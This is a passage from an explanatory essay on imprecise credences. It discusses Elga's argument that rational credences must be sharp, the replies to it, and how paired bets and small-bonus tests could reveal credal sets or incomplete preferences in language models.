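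| | If *H* is true | If *H* is false | Expected value at credence *x* | Across the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 | 15 − 25*x* | −$5 to $12.50 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 | 25*x* − 10 | −$7.50 to $10 |
| Both | +$5 | +$5 | 5 | $5 |

An agent with a precise credence *x* takes Bet A if *x* is below 0.6 and Bet B if *x* is above 0.4, so it always takes at least one. Under the imprecise credence, each bet has a negative expected value on some of the probability functions in the set, so it seems natural to allow the agent to refuse either one. But an agent that refuses both gives up a guaranteed $5. Elga thinks no perfectly rational agent would do so, though he admits he has no further argument for this.

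Elga then considers three repairs. First, the agent could bet as if its credence were the midpoint of the range, 0.45. It would then take both bets, but it would also value a ticket that pays $100 on *H* at exactly $45, and an exact price is as hard to justify as an exact credence. Second, refusing Bet A could narrow the agent's credence to between 0.6 and 0.8, which would lead it to accept Bet B. But its opinion about the rain would then have changed without new evidence. Third, a rule could forbid refusing Bet B after refusing Bet A. Elga objects that Bet B offers the same money whether or not anyone has mentioned Bet A, so an agent that cares only about money has no reason to treat the two situations differently.

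Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that an imprecise agent can make reasonable sequences of choices without them. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, points out that Elga's argument targets a permissive rule, which allows any option that is best according to at least one function in the set, and that Elga calculates the value of each bet as if the other did not exist. He also proves that a slightly weaker version of Elga's principle is compatible with at least one standard rule for credal sets.

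*Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour* (Mahtani 2016) shows how the reply works under the worst-case rule. If the agent has accepted Bet A, adding Bet B guarantees $5, while refusing it leaves a worst case of −$5, so the agent will accept it. If the agent has refused Bet A, accepting Bet B has a worst case of −$7.50, while refusing it guarantees $0, so the agent will refuse it. An agent that foresees this is choosing between a certain $5 and nothing, so it accepts Bet A.

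Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that the worst-case rule escapes his argument, but notes that the rule has its own drawbacks, such as sometimes requiring an agent to pay to avoid relevant information. Mahtani rejects the reply for the more general reason that it requires the agent to predict its own later choice. She argues that agents with imprecise credences bet too unstably to do this. The reply clearly fails for permissive rules, which allow either response to Bet B.

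Even a sound argument about rationality would not show that a trained model has precise credences, but the two bets could still be useful in an experiment. If the experimenter tells a model in advance that both bets are coming and it refuses both, no precise credence can explain its choices, even if it is risk-averse, because the two together guarantee a $5 gain. If the experimenter offers the bets in separate chats, however, a risk-averse agent with a precise credence of 0.5 might refuse both. Accepting both bets would tell us little, since any model that adds up the payoffs will take the guaranteed $5. A fair coin would again serve as a control, since a model that refuses the same bets on the coin is probably avoiding gambling in general.

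### Adding a small bonus

An agent that picks neither of two options may be indifferent between them or unable to rank them. Adding a small bonus to one option distinguishes these possibilities. An agent that is indifferent between X and Y should prefer X plus a dollar to Y, because X plus a dollar is better than X, and X is as good as Y. If it still has no preference, it wasn't indifferent, and its preferences are *incomplete*.

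One ticket pays $100 if the small firm, whose survival has a probability of 0.9 to 0.999, is still trading next month. Another pays $100 if a ball drawn from an urn with 95 red balls out of 100 is red. The urn ticket is worth $95, while the firm ticket is worth anything from $90 to $99.90. An agent that prefers an option only when every probability function in its set gives that option a higher expected value will have no preference between the tickets. Adding a $1 bonus raises the urn ticket's value to $96, which is still inside the range, so the agent still has no preference. It will prefer the urn ticket only when the bonus reaches about $5. A precise agent with a credence of 0.95 in the firm's survival would be indifferent at first, but would prefer the urn ticket with the $1 bonus.

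The bonus test doesn't detect every agent with a credal set. Under the worst-case rule, the firm ticket is worth exactly $90, so the agent prefers the urn ticket from the start. Such an agent has complete preferences, but two Ellsberg choices can reveal its credal set, so the two tests complement each other.

*Sparks of Rationality* includes a simpler test of completeness. The model makes each choice twice, with the options in opposite orders, and an answer such as "undecidable" or a choice that depends on the order counts as a violation. The test adds no bonus to either option, so an indifferent agent that always picked the first one would fail, even though indifference is compatible with complete preferences. The answers can also be unreliable. In one response, Qwen3 was offered $20 or $30, reasoned that it should answer "Indifferent" because it cannot receive money, and then chose the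 $30.

A model that must pick an option can't directly express a lack of preference, so the experimenter would repeat the question and measure how often the model picks each one. Noise in these choices can look like incomplete preferences. Suppose a precise agent's chance of choosing the better option is 1/(1 + exp(−*d*/5)), where *d* is the difference in value in dollars. Adding a $1 bonus to one of two equally valued options then raises its share of choices from 50% to only 55%. To estimate the noise, the experimenter could first test the bonus on two urns with known contents. If the bonus shifts choices between these urns but not between an urn and the firm, that would suggest incomplete preferences.

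Incomplete preferences may also come from an agent's values. A person may be unable to rank a concert against a good dinner even with no uncertainty about either, and adding a dollar to one probably won't help. Experiments can separate this source from uncertainty by varying the odds and the prizes independently.

| Options | Odds | Prizes | Likely source of a gap that a bonus doesn't close |
|---|---|---|---|
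| $100 if the firm survives, or $100 on a red ball | Unclear for the firm | The same | Credences |
| A concert for certain, or a dinner for certain | Known | Different | Values |
| A concert if the firm survives, or a dinner on a red ball | Unclear for the firm | Different | Either or both |

If both bets offer the same prize, an agent that cares only about the prize needs to judge only which event is more probable. The experimenter can also improve the urn bet by replacing one black ball with a red one instead of raising the prize, so that the test doesn't depend on how the agent values an extra dollar.

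If the gap comes from the model's credences, it should start and end at the same numbers of red balls when the prize on both tickets changes from $100 to a concert. It should also narrow after the model reads the firm's accounts. That information would not help the model rank the concert against the dinner.
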